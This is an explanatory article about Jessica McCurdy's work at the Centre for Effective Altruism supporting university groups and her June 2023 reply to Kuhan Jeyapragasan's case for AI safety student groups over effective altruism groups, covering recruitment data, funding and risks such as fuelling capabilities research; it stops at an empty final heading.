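# Jessica McCurdy on AI safety student groups and effective altruism groups

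## University groups and CEA's support for them in 2022

Jessica McCurdy worked until 2026 at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism groups and runs conferences, courses and an online forum. Much of her work there was helping students start and run groups at their universities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members ask how to do the most good with limited time and money, and act on the answers. Its student groups introduce people to that question without committing them to one problem, so members may end up working on global poverty, farm animal welfare, pandemics or the risks from advanced AI. Starting in 2022, students at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere also founded groups only for AI safety, and organizers had to decide which kind to run. McCurdy addressed that choice in a June 2023 post. By then she had helped start dozens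 of EA groups and published advice on how to run one.

### What an EA group does in a term

Organizers start the year with publicity, because students are most open to new clubs in the first weeks. They put up posters, staff a table at the activities fair and email every mailing list they can reach. *Building a campus EA group in no time*, a guide for students, includes all the emails that Princeton's group sent in a year for organizers to reuse.

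Organizers use the publicity to fill an introductory course, which they call a fellowship or a seminar. A small group reads set texts and meets weekly to discuss them; the online version that CEA ran had about eight sessions. *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) reports that in autumn 2021 seven new groups that CEA was mentoring took 105 students through such a course, about 15 per group. After the course, organizers meet the keenest members one to one, take them on retreats and to conferences, and encourage them to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, an organization that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit. Groups also play board games and go to the beach, since people find it easier to talk about their deepest values among friends.

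Open Philanthropy, the main funder of student groups in this period, cared about the groups' effect on careers. Bergal and Zabel, who worked there, set out their reasons in August 2022. Their team had asked people working on the projects it valued most what had put them on that path. Respondents gave EA groups 6 to 7 percent of the credit they assigned to EA organizations, writings and similar sources. Student groups received two thirds to three quarters of that, or about 4 to 5 percent of the total. Whether that is a lot depends on what the groups cost, and Zabel wrote that the team could not easily share its cost-effectiveness estimates. The figures also rely on the memories of people who were already doing work the funder valued. Zabel also put weight on the finding that groups' success varied greatly even among the top universities. She was fairly confident that raising an organizer's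 pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a very strong group 5 percentage points more likely.

Stanford's group is an example of that variation. It had been weak for years until 2019, when one organizer spent long hours talking to a few interested newcomers, including Kuhan Jeyapragasan, about taking over. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, Jeyapragasan recalls that within a year the group was among the largest in the movement.

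### McCurdy and the University Group Accelerator Program

McCurdy began as a student organizer at Yale, where she studied cognitive science, led Yale EA, helped start groups elsewhere and created trainings for their organizers, according to her Centre for Effective Altruism staff biography, *Jessica McCurdy*. On a 2023 conference panel, *Community building in effective altruism*, she joked that running the group had taught her far more practical skills than her classes. She also said that a retreat she ran had led to "possibly" two hires at Open Philanthropy that would not have happened otherwise.

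McCurdy moved from part-time to full-time work at CEA over the winter of 2021–22 to find ways of supporting many universities at once. The result was the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), which she ran with her colleague Jesse Rothman. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing CEA's University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP)*, the program was meant to take a university from a couple of interested students to a mid-sized group. New organizers received a stipend, regular calls with an experienced mentor, a sample semester schedule and help running their first introductory course. Seven groups took part in the autumn pilot, and thirty joined in spring 2022.

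McCurdy made the case for this work in *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a talk at EAGxBoston 2022, a regional EA conference. She argued that most people need decades to build the expertise and influence for high-impact work, but that organizing a university group may be an exception, open to people in their early twenties. Students have not yet settled on a career, they are forming their circle of friends, and they know their own campus better than any outsider. Her slides listed 15 universities for spring 2021, 65 for autumn 2022 and, with a question mark, 200 for 2024, by which time a majority of students at the top 200 would have heard of EA. She also advised some of her audience against organizing a group, including people still learning the ideas themselves and those with an opportunity they could not delay.

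As examples of what organizers' recruits had gone on to do, McCurdy cited plant-based meat in fast-food chains, $16 billion of pandemic funding and a job at the White House. She was promoting the breadth of the movement, and she listed benefits to the organizers themselves, including working out which problem most deserves their time (cause prioritization).

### Why CEA closed its programme for focus universities

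While UGAP was growing, CEA stopped working with the most established groups. It had run a separate programme for "focus universities", a short list of leading institutions where it paid organizers, some of them full time. On 13 April 2022 Joan Gass, then CEA's Head of Groups, announced in a post that this programme would end. She directed organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, which had two new fellowships. One was for part-time and full-time organizers at any university. The other, the Century Fellowship, offered a few promising people two years of support worth more than $100,000 a year. Gass called the change tactical and wrote that CEA was as excited about work at these universities as before.

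Her main reason was that the groups team had tried to serve too many kinds of organizer at once: those at focus universities, those starting new university groups, and those running city and national groups. Demand for basic services at focus universities had more than tripled in a year. The team kept hiring to meet it, and Gass spent so much time recruiting that she was seldom on campus to learn what organizers needed. CEA had guessed wrong about some of those needs. Organizers had said they wanted management and career stability, so CEA built a job around both, but found that weekly remote management calls helped less than it had hoped.

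Gass also worried that CEA seemed to "own" the whole field and so discouraged others from trying things. She thought there was some evidence that this had already happened at focus universities.

Gass mentioned AI safety only in a single parenthesis. She wrote that some of the staff working on focus universities were drawn to projects that she thought fitted better outside her team, such as entrepreneurial work at campus centres, matching mentors at events, and direct AI safety field-building (increasing the number and skill of people working on AI safety). Her remark concerned which team should do this work, and she did not judge its value. Still, CEA's groups team was leaving AI-specific organizing to others just as the first AI safety student groups were forming.

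The numbers behind the decision came mostly from a January 2022 survey. CEA asked "some full-time group organizers" at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate 13 kinds of CEA support and 8 kinds from other people and organizations, on a scale from 1 to 7. CEA's services averaged 4.2 and the others' averaged 5.1. Cambridge's online courses on particular causes scored highest, at 6.0. CEA separately surveyed organizers of younger groups at focus universities, who gave CEA's services 4.8 and the others' 5.4.

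Gass listed several reasons for caution. CEA had divided its own services more finely, which may have lowered the scores of individual items. Some of its retreats were for less involved organizers, not the respondents. A service with a low average can also be worth running if a few organizers find it very useful and the rest can ignore it. With so few universities and an unstated number of respondents, a gap of 0.9 points is weak evidence about quality. It does support Gass's modest conclusion that CEA might do better to leave the space to others if they had the interest and capacity to fill it.

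For contrast, Gass pointed to UGAP, which had supported 32 groups and had "a stellar user rating of 9.1/10". Six days earlier, Rothman and Gledhill had reported 9.1 as the score for the pilot, based on how likely organizers at seven groups were to recommend the programme, so the rating doesn't cover all 32 groups. It also can't be compared with the 4.2, which measured how useful a service was, because the question was different and the respondents were beginners.

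The closure split support for student groups between two organizations with different aims. CEA trained beginners in EA. Open Philanthropy paid organizers but offered no mentoring, and Bergal and Zabel wanted to fund a wider range of groups than CEA had, including groups on AI safety, forecasting and rationality. They would still fund EA groups, even those mainly concerned with present-day problems such as poverty, although the money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, which exists to improve the long-term future. By August they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly. The EA Forum's *University groups* lists a notice from 19 August in which the EA Infrastructure Fund, another source of organizers' pay, announced that it was ending most of its university group funding. The split between CEA and Open Philanthropy lasted until December 2024,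 when Open Philanthropy announced that it was passing EA group funding back to CEA.

### UGAP after the closure

Gass left CEA in June 2022. In *CEA's Managing Director is leaving CEA*, Dalton (2022) named McCurdy, Rothman and Rob Gledhill as the people who would continue Gass's work, with McCurdy and Rothman responsible for the university work. Demand rose quickly, and by late July 97 universities had applied for the autumn round. CEA ran a two-week starter course for 81 groups from more than 20 countries. In a retrospective for CEA that October, McCurdy was glad to have scaled fast but acknowledged that rapid growth and limited staff had caused problems, and that organizers had found the separate starter course confusing.

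Sixty-three groups completed the main programme that autumn. *Retrospective* (Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023) reports a likelihood-to-recommend score of 9.04 from 58 organizers, so the pilot's rating held up when the programme was nine times the size. Almost 700 people finished an introductory course at these groups in 2022.

It is harder to tell what the programme added. Of the 20 organizers who described what they would have done without UGAP, ten said their semester would have looked the same or very similar, six said they would not have run an introductory course, and three said they would not have been organizers. CEA also asked how many members had become "highly engaged", its term for people who take significant action on EA ideas. Organizers at 27 groups counted 55 to 66 new ones that semester. The team distrusted the measure and thought that organizers overcounted. Its own "very,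 very rough guess" was that 15 to 25 people were highly engaged because their group existed. It also passed on individual stories, including that of two course members and an organizer who were starting an AI safety hub in their city, which suggests that an EA group could lead people to AI safety without having that as its purpose.

### McCurdy's advice to new organizers

On 29 July 2022 McCurdy published *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (McCurdy, 2022), which set out what her team told organizers at the start of UGAP. She wrote that colleagues on the groups team had reviewed the post but nobody elsewhere at CEA had, and that it did not represent CEA's opinions as a whole. Much of the wording came from the Global Challenges Project, another organization that supported student groups. She described the points as current best guesses, better suited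 to preventing a bad group than to making a great one.

Criticism had partly prompted the post. She named several pieces as influences, including *Bad omens in current community building*, which argued that student groups were trying to engage as many new people as possible at the expense of good reasoning, and were driving away the people EA most needed.

McCurdy's first piece of advice was to put truth-seeking ahead of persuasion. An organizer who does not know the answer to a question should admit it and look for one with the person who asked. "You are not a teacher," she wrote. "You are a fellow explorer." Organizers also need knowledge, because good students will not stay with someone who has nothing to tell them, so she suggested spending more than a fifth of their time learning, and perhaps over 60 percent of it during breaks. She wanted them to form detailed views of their own and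 report those rather than an "EA canon". Aaron Bergman replied in a comment that organizers already erred towards humility. He argued that a newcomer who asks whether biodiversity matters often wants to know what people in EA think, and that there is a fairly clear answer to give. He was objecting to vagueness, which McCurdy's insistence on honest and informed answers also rules out.

She then recommended depth over breadth. Organizers could spend 90 percent of their time recruiting in the first two weeks of the semester, but should then give most of their attention to the few members who want to reason carefully and act on their conclusions. She thought someone who chooses a career through "carefully considered cause prioritization" would do orders of magnitude more good than someone who only redirects some donations. Attendance is a poor target, since free snacks will raise it. Her advice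 is in tension with the goal in her Boston talk that most students at 200 universities should hear of EA, although she allowed in a footnote that larger groups could do more broad outreach.

McCurdy said the organizer's role was to "empower and enable talent, not to evangelize or persuade". Some people would look at the core ideas and leave, and she told organizers to let them go after a few friendly messages. She also told them to check whether women, ethnic minorities or poorer students were leaving disproportionately, which would suggest that the group was unwelcoming, but not to change the ideas to keep people. She singled out impartiality and cause-neutrality (not committing in advance to any one problem) as central to EA's value.

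A group that follows this advice cannot just recruit for AI safety. A student might finish the introductory course, study the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, find it weak and go into farm animal welfare. AI safety would lose a potential recruit, but by McCurdy's standards the group would have done its job, provided that the student had thought it through. An organizer who tried to prevent this by hiding the argument's weak points or pressing harder would break the advice on honesty and persuasion.

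McCurdy also told organizers to distribute their time "proportionately to impact", and an estimate of impact depends on which problems one thinks matter most. An organizer already convinced that AI matters more than everything else could follow that sentence and give most of the one-to-one meetings to computer science students, although the rest of McCurdy's advice discourages this.

The advice also has a drawback for anyone who cares mainly about AI. It implies that an EA group should be prepared to lose a machine learning student who worries about AI but has no interest in comparing it with malaria or factory farming.

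## The case for separate AI safety groups, 2022 to June 2023

The first AI safety groups sought students who were curious about AI, whatever they thought of EA. Undergraduates started the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022, according to The Harvard Crimson. At first, about 15 Harvard and MIT students met weekly to read papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. One reader of the launch post, *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, liked that the group was "research focused, as opposed to pure community building", and hoped that trying different kinds of student group would show what works.

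Elsewhere, AI safety activities mostly began inside EA groups. MIT's EA group had a new AI safety club that spring, and by the end of the year MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) was a large, separate organization. Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) was planning sessions where members would work together and hold each other to their goals. All three universities ran AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, had written in January 2021. In its standard form, groups of four to six people read for two and a half hours a week, then discuss the reading with a facilitator for an hour and a half.

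### The 2022 argument over AI safety groups

Organizers disagreed early about whether students should run AI safety groups at all. In early 2022, a writer on the EA Forum reported that many university organizers were thinking of focusing their groups heavily on AI safety, and argued that this was a poor use of their time. Redwood Research, a safety research organization, and the AI company Anthropic had recently had about 100 applicants for each technical job. The writer thought it would be difficult to sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1 percent of members could find work, and added that student clubs spend much of their time on things that do not make members more employable. The writer therefore suggested that organizers who believed AI mattered most consider leaving their groups and going into recruiting, where they would build a route into AI safety jobs. Online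 courses and skills workshops shared between universities could, the writer argued, do most of what a successful club would do while taking far less of organizers' time.

An organizer of Georgia Tech's EA group replied that the two employers drew so many unqualified applicants because their job ads listed almost no firm requirements. The organizer thought it made more sense to ask how much harder it was to get a job in AI safety than in AI generally, since ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are scarce. Georgia Tech already had more than 35 people in its AI safety course and was considering a separate club. The organizer did not want EA clubs to focus entirely on AI safety, or to suggest that every member should seek an AI safety job.

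The 1 percent figure was weak support for the argument because it came from applications to two employers in recent hiring rounds. A second-year student whom those employers would reject might succeed elsewhere or a few years later. The point about organizers' time doesn't depend on the figure, though.

Another forum post in 2022 called AI safety groups a promising way to get more people working on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Most students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. The author knew of more than 80 EA university groups but only 16 groups with substantial AI safety activities, though that number rose to about 30 by November. A local reading course could attract dozens of people, many of whom an EA group would not have reached. A busy organizer could instead spend a couple of hours advertising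 somebody else's online course. The author also thought a group could do harm by giving students a poor impression of AI safety or by making them keen to build powerful AI sooner.

The post was only partly a case for separate groups. Most of the 16 groups were EA groups, and the author thought a group's name did not matter much overall. The name mattered mainly for marketing, because to most computer science students "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers.

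Some people in AI safety opposed rapid growth of any kind. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, a later post, an influential 2022 memo argued that "mass movement building" would dilute the quality of the field. The post objects that the leading AI companies went on to double or triple in size every year, apparently without worrying about dilution. But a small field with few mentors may not be able to train newcomers on the job as a company can.

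Starting a group could also delay the organizers' own development. In a forum discussion, Mukobi did not recommend that every student keen on AI safety start one, but said it might be worth doing for those who had help and thought they could have a big impact.

### What Harvard and MIT ran in autumn 2022

The Harvard and MIT organizers tried the idea on a large scale that autumn and described the results in December in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. More than 230 people applied for their introductory course, and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. About 60 were still attending when the post appeared, including graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science. EA groups in CEA's accelerator programme averaged about 11 finishers each that year, but most of those groups were new. Harvard and MIT had over a dozen organizers working more than 10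 hours a week, several of them close to full time.

The organizers advertised on the mailing lists and chat channels of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They pitched alignment as a fascinating technical problem that also happens to be extremely important. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. Participants did the reading during the meeting, over food, so the organizers extended Ngo's seven weekly sessions to ten two-hour sessions. When the groups that met early in the week got little out of a text, the organizers tried to replace it before the later groups met.

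The course was the largest of several programmes. Two groups on AI governance began with 15 people and kept 14, although one commenter suspected that the participants were already committed to the subject. Two retreats brought together 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and several participants said afterwards that they were significantly more likely to enter the field. MAIA still runs a weekend retreat with the Harvard group every semester. The organizers also planned a machine learning bootcamp for January 2023 with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a new organization that Kuhan Jeyapragasan, formerly of Stanford's EA group, helped set up.

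HAIST held almost all its meetings in its own office, which the organizers thought had led to many conversations between newcomers and experienced members. MAIA met in classrooms scattered around campus and lost far more of its participants. The organizers were unsure why, but suggested the lack of an office, a later start, fewer groups of friends joining together, and MIT students' particular dislike of reading groups. Offices and staff are expensive, and most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* records a grant of $387,741 for outreach and education, including support for both groups, and another of $1.17 million towards the groups' operating costs. Open Philanthropy gave a further $151,678 to lease the Harvard office.

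The organizers most regretted that the introductory course took up more of the term than they had planned, leaving less time for machine learning skills and research. A research programme matched 20 students with mentors, but it started only in late October, so most of the students did little research. One organizer estimated in the comments that there were six to ten projects, that almost none of the students had done research before, and that most of the value came from what they learned. This organizer advised groups without experienced mentors to teach machine learning skills instead, which is close to what the critic of early 2022 had wanted.

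The order of the course's topics was also a problem. Many participants' favourite topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. The organizers wanted to teach the technical material earlier, but the organizer who answered comments saw an advantage in the old order. Any course on AI attracts people who are excited by the technology and care little about safety, and starting with several weeks on safety lets them drop out before anyone spends time teaching them. Teaching the technical material earlier would probably improve retention, partly by keeping these students.

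### Jeyapragasan's case for AI safety groups

Jeyapragasan had worked on both kinds of group. At Stanford he had also run the Existential Risks Initiative, and over the past year he had helped run MAIA and assisted with HAIST's programmes. On 26 June 2023, during a fortnight of forum posts on EA strategy, he argued that AI safety groups generally did more good than EA groups, at least for organizers able to run either kind well. He assumed that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good. Anyone who rejects that assumption, or who wants students to judge it for themselves, can accept all his evidence and still prefer an EA group. Twenty-five minutes after his post, McCurdy (2023) published a companion piece, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* ("AIS" is AI safety).

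His evidence was mostly about recruitment. At MIT, AI safety programmes had drawn about five times as many applications as EA programmes with similar outreach, and the gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. AI safety activities attracted about two dozen winners and top performers in international competitions, such as the mathematics and science olympiads, and students with significant research experience, while very few took part in EA activities. He thought the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly smaller ratios. Graduate students and professors had also been much more willing to get involved in AI safety than in EA.

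Jeyapragasan called this "experimental data", but it was an organizer's comparison of programmes he had worked on, not an experiment. He gave neither the number of applications behind the ratio nor a measure of "similar" outreach. Applications are also a very early sign of success, and the ratio came from MIT, where the AI safety programmes had the most trouble keeping people. A technical university is also where one would most expect AI to attract more students than altruism. The figures are decent evidence that the AI safety label attracted more students with technical skills at a few top universities, but they can't show how many of those students would go on to work on AI safety or would have done so anyway.

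A commenter from Carnegie Mellon had also seen a lot of interest in AI safety there, and little overlap between attendees of AI safety events and EA events. If that is typical, a separate AI safety group would mostly attract people who don't attend the EA group.

Jeyapragasan also gave reasons that didn't depend on the numbers. Someone who runs an AI safety group has to understand the subject, which keeps out organizers who don't and leaves the rest better prepared to move into research or policy. EA organizing has no such requirement. He also observed that many, perhaps most, people who work full time on AI risk are not mainly motivated by impartial concern for future generations, so a group that begins with that concern may put off people who would have been useful.

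He expected AI safety groups to keep much of EA's thinking, since members still have to choose between technical research, policy and other routes, and to ask which would reduce the risk most. He thought, though with low confidence, that the most involved students did approach the problem this way and weren't just looking for the most stimulating puzzle. He admitted that AI safety groups put less emphasis on truth-seeking, the first item in McCurdy's advice to new EA organizers, and that raising it there felt slightly unnatural. He therefore wanted organizers who were strongly motivated to reduce existential risk, because he doubted that a group would keep prioritizing well without them.

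EA's reputation had suffered too, above all from the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Jeyapragasan gave this as a reason to prefer AI safety groups, but added that students at top universities seemed to care much less than he had expected and that most saw FTX as a story about crypto. His related point about spending is stronger. Paid organizers and rented offices look odd in a charity club, but less so in a technical one.

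### His doubts, and the question of capabilities research

Jeyapragasan listed several doubts. AI safety groups had not existed long enough for anyone to know whether promising recruits would go on to useful careers, while EA groups had a longer record. Ethical commitment might matter more than he thought in keeping people on a difficult career path. A student who joined out of self-interest might realise that one person can do little to reduce the danger, and leave. Many of the people he expected to have the most impact had come to EA first and moved to AI later. With AI now in the news, students might find the subject without a group. He concluded only that additional resources should lean towards AI safety, and that EA groups should continue.

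One commenter accused him of putting "all our eggs in one highly speculative basket", but this overstates his proposal, which was only about additional resources. Another made the better point that people who join EA often give it a large part of their lives and stay for years, and nobody yet knew whether AI safety groups would produce the same loyalty.

The longest discussion was about capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Jeyapragasan thought past writing and organizing on alignment had significantly sped up this research, and had possibly advanced capabilities more than safety. But he believed so many people were now excited about AI that a group might do good on balance even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

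A reader asked him what he thought the real ratio was. Posting as kuhanj, he guessed about one capabilities researcher per 20 safety researchers, with a range of one per 10 to one per 50, but said, "I don't really trust my numbers though." He reasoned that students who join an AI safety group are generally interested in AI already, so the group is seldom the cause if they end up in capabilities work. He suspected that EA groups might do more to introduce people to AI.

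Quadratic Reciprocity, a pseudonymous commenter, would have been surprised if the proportion going into capabilities work was that low, or even as low as one for every ten. Data would be hard to collect, because most of a university group's effect comes several years after students join. Another commenter knew people who had completed AI safety programmes, could not or would not find safety jobs, and now worked on capabilities. A third had heard participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, joke about having to do the same. These anecdotes can't settle the ratio, but they make the job shortage debated in 2022 look more serious. The critic in that debate had worried about wasted effort, but these comments suggest that some people who missed out on safety jobs were helping to build more powerful AI.

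Another commenter mentioned an estimate that the whole field had 20 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, a ratio that is easy to mistake for the inverse of Jeyapragasan's guess. The commenter suggested that groups should at least not make that balance worse. Nearly any group would meet this standard, because even if half its recruits went into capabilities research, safety researchers would become a larger share of the total. But a ratio doesn't account for speed. If both kinds of research doubled, the balance would be the same and dangerous systems would probably arrive sooner.

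Quadratic Reciprocity, who knew recent graduates applying for both kinds of job, thought winning over individual students mattered less than changing what they would find when they graduated. That meant better arguments about the risk, more safety organizations doing useful work, and more help for engineers already in the industry.

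## McCurdy's answer of June 2023

McCurdy wrote the first version of her post for a retreat. In May 2023, shortly before a large EA conference in London, her team brought together university organizers, mostly experienced ones from established EA groups, according to CEA's review of that summer (2023). She warned that the version she posted on the forum in June was messy, made some unsubstantiated claims and fell short of her standards for a wide audience.

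She was writing for organizers who already thought AI safety might be the most important problem, and she didn't argue that it was. The post was a companion to Jeyapragasan's *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" is community building), and she asked people not to read it on its own. Since he favoured AI safety groups, she concentrated on reasons not to run one, but she was "fairly confused" about which kind of group was worth more and thought both were "plausibly very high value". In a footnote, she wondered whether she should get some experience with an AI safety group herself so that she could help organizers there.

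McCurdy deliberately used "continuum" in her title because an organizer can move some effort towards AI safety and keep the rest of an EA group going. She noted in a disclaimer that some of her arguments treat an EA group as a way of producing AI safety workers, but that she generally thought it was bad to build an EA group to push people into particular careers. She linked there to her 2022 advice against persuasion.

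### Personal fit

McCurdy thought organizers should do whatever they would be excellent at, "within reason", and she doubted that every great EA organizer would be great at running an AI safety group. An organizer of a technical group needs to know the subject well or be excited about learning it. Someone who cares about doing good may find machine learning dull and struggle to hold the interest of students who love it. She added, more tentatively, that AI safety organizers need more credibility with academics, because professors were interested in the topic and a bad first impression could be damaging. She took most of these points from Jeyapragasan.

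She also gave reasons why a reader might be better suited to AI safety than they thought. Interests change, as hers had. She once believed she should promote earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), but had since moved towards promoting careers that address problems directly. Someone with little interest in machine learning could run a group on AI governance. And much of the work in any group is collecting email addresses and sending messages on time, which anyone can do if others lead the discussions and research projects.

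McCurdy pointed out that an organizer who stays with the EA group might find a better person there to start an AI safety group. Staying therefore doesn't necessarily leave the university without one.

### An excellent EA group or a mediocre AI safety group

EA groups also produce people who work on AI safety, so McCurdy thought it plausible that an excellent EA group would produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. In a footnote, she called this "a bit handwavey" and said she was unsure there was enough evidence for it, though she leaned towards believing it.

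McCurdy did no calculation, but Jeyapragasan's report of five times as many applications at MIT makes a rough, illustrative one possible. Suppose an EA group gets 40 applicants and an AI safety group gets 200. If 5 percent of the AI safety applicants end up working in the field, that group produces ten people. The EA group would need 25 percent of its applicants to enter the field to match it. With five times the applicants, the AI safety group produces more people who work in the field unless the EA group's applicants are at least five times as likely to enter it.

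That would be hard for an EA group. But the five-to-one ratio came from a well-funded AI safety group with strong organizers, and McCurdy was asking about a mediocre one. If a mediocre group had only 80 applicants, the same 5 percent would be four people, and the EA group could match that with 10 percent of its applicants.

Some recruits would also have entered the field without any group. Suppose this is true of five of the large AI safety group's ten recruits, because they were already interested in AI, but of only one recruit from the EA group. The EA group would then need six recruits, or 15 percent of its applicants, for each group to add five people to the field. That is three times the AI safety group's rate, rather than the five times needed without this adjustment.

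Nobody knew the real rates in 2023. Years later, McCurdy wrote that a former co-organizer had sent her a list of 15 people from their EA group who were now working on global catastrophic risks, some in very influential positions in American AI policy. She acknowledged that her group had done better than the median group. The list shows that an EA group can supply such people, but calculating a rate would also require the number of students who passed through the group.

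The choice also depends on who else could run the groups. Suppose an organizer would get six people into AI safety by running the EA group and four by running an AI safety group. If nobody else would run either, the organizer should stay with the EA group. But suppose a friend could take over the EA group and get five people into the field, while nobody else would start an AI safety group. Then nine people enter the field if the organizer switches and six if the organizer stays. If the friend is instead a machine learning student who would get ten people into the field by running an AI safety group but only two by running the EA group, sixteen enter if the organizer stays and six if the organizer switches. An organizer's own talents are therefore not enough to decide by, and it is worth finding out first who would run the other group.

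### Track records

McCurdy thought EA groups had a pretty good record, and that some were too good to hand to a weaker successor. Her evidence was that almost everyone at the May summit had been influenced by one, which is weak support because the summit was for people who ran EA groups. Her colleague Rob Gledhill had a better figure in *Why EA community building*: 42 percent of respondents to a 2020 survey on EA and longtermism mentioned local groups. McCurdy's later talk *Rekindling the Fire* cited survey data in which respondents mentioned university groups more than any other community-building effort. But a mention doesn't show much influence, and the people Bergal and Zabel surveyed had given student groups only a small share of the credit.

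She also thought EA groups were fairly good at attracting people who think very carefully about problems. Anyone who wants such people to run AI safety groups therefore has a reason to keep EA groups.

McCurdy acknowledged that AI safety groups had had some successes but gave four reasons not to expect the same elsewhere. The groups were about a year old and might not last. They were at top universities. Their founders were very talented and shared her goals, which might not be true of the next organizers. They also had a lot of money, so they might be less cost-effective than they looked. The Harvard group was still new when The Harvard Crimson reported on it in March 2023, with 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship.

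These are good reasons for uncertainty, but some of them apply to EA groups too. Stanford's EA group had depended on a few able people, and CEA had paid organizers at leading universities. EA groups' main advantage was that enough of them had survived changes of leadership for people to know it could be done.

McCurdy also said that, historically, one kind of group has tended to crowd out the rest. There used to be student groups for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, but EA groups replaced almost all of them. She suggested that organizers who didn't want AI safety groups to do the same to EA groups might need to work to prevent it. In her example, however, broad groups displaced narrower ones, so it doesn't show that a narrow group would displace a broad one. Gledhill described how that could happen if all the best organizers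 chose one kind of group, leaving the other to become irrelevant or disappear.

### Keeping options open

An organizer may think AI is probably the most important problem and still not want to put all their resources into it. McCurdy mentioned worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several plausible views about what matters because any one could be wrong. Someone might also discover a more important problem. Views about what the AI safety field needs change quickly, and some of the people it turns out to need may be more interested in how to do good in general than in AI. Gledhill added that the risks from AI might not take the form people in EA expect, in which case a network of people who care about EA ideas would be useful.

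McCurdy countered that many successful movements had focused on a specific problem rather than a general ideology. She gave no examples, but the point is serious for her audience. A group focused on one problem can teach the relevant skills from the first week.

The argument for keeping options open is also stronger for the movement than for any single organizer. If one university swaps its EA group for an AI safety group, dozens of EA groups remain and the movement loses little flexibility, but if every organizer reasons this way, most EA groups disappear. An organizer who accepts the argument therefore needs to know roughly what organizers elsewhere are doing, which they can learn at a summit like the one in May.

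### Risks

McCurdy thought it was plausibly easier to do harm with an AI safety group than with an EA group, for example by causing more capabilities research. She was specifically concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Students had heard the excitement about AI, but she was unsure whether they expected the world to look completely different in 20 years. A safety group might give them that idea, and some might then want to build AGI.

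She guessed that the extra harm would be small, because commercial pressure affected capabilities research far more than student groups did, although she was less sure that this held for AGI. She also said that AI companies had no trouble hiring capabilities researchers, so one more from a student group would probably change little unless that person was brilliant. She would rather have a brilliant person work on safety, or stay out of AI altogether. This exception matters because the AI safety groups were proudest of attracting brilliant students.

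Another risk was that students would damage the field's credibility by annoying professors who wanted to hear about AI safety, or by explaining it badly. Jeyapragasan's success in engaging professors is compatible with this risk, since a group that reaches more professors has more chances to make a good or bad impression.

McCurdy also worried about habits of reasoning, which she thought were a less natural part of AI safety groups than of EA groups. Jeyapragasan had partly conceded this. She thought EA groups were much better at reasoning than most populations, though not superb. If they fell short even with careful reasoning built into their courses, she expected groups whose courses lacked it to do worse.

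The doubt she labelled "weakest" was whether student groups, as people usually imagine them, suit AI safety at all. She started from the people the field needed and worked backwards to the programmes most likely to find them:

- For theorists, she thought of a worldwide search for talent, special programmes and targeted recruiting.
- For senior researchers, she thought of recruiting from PhD programmes, and perhaps groups at workplaces or outreach to academics.
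- For project managers, she thought of a network of consultants, workplace groups, training and recruiting.

McCurdy's reasoning favoured something closer to what the Harvard and MIT groups were doing than to a social club for undergraduates, so she suggested that a reader's decision might depend on how well they could run a research programme. She added that needs change quickly, that the field might soon have a use for many junior researchers, and that policy might already have more junior jobs.

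She reasoned differently about EA groups, starting from the students. Many were asking how to make a difference with their careers, and few resources existed to help them. Some had an intense desire to help as many others as possible. She saw this as closer to a way of life than a career interest, which made it important to have friends with the same values. So she thought an ordinary social group made more sense for EA.

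The comparison is uneven. If she had started with the jobs EA most wanted to fill, she might not have arrived at weekly dinners for undergraduates either. If she had started with students who were worried about AI and had nobody to discuss it with, an AI safety club would have looked sensible. Her list also describes people who are nearly ready for a job, but a PhD student whom the field recruits in 2028 may have been an undergraduate in 2023. There is also some later evidence against her view. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) reports that surveys and interviews suggest past efforts to bring people into the field had large effects on those who work in it now, though those efforts include much more than undergraduate groups.

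### Her plan for the next one or two years

McCurdy included an appendix because someone had told her to. In it she gave an "extremely rough guess", more a proposal than a prediction, at what people might want the landscape to look like in one to two years.

The top 5 to 15 universities for AI would have very well-run AI safety groups, with part-time to full-time staff. These groups would work with professors and graduate students, train members and help them into jobs. The same universities would also have EA groups, where people who cared deeply about the world could work out which problems mattered most. McCurdy wanted people to stay in touch with these EA groups in case they changed their minds about priorities. She didn't want the groups to recruit as many people as possible. CEA or someone else would keep starting new EA groups in the style of UGAP. She thought these new groups reached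 more people who would otherwise have missed EA, and that they needed someone to champion them.

Few of the organizers her team supported were at a top AI university, so for most of them this plan meant continuing to run an EA group. The plan was most demanding for the universities on her list, which would each need enough good organizers for two groups. Staying in touch would also be harder if the two groups shared as few members as the groups at Carnegie Mellon did.

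### The criticism from Columbia

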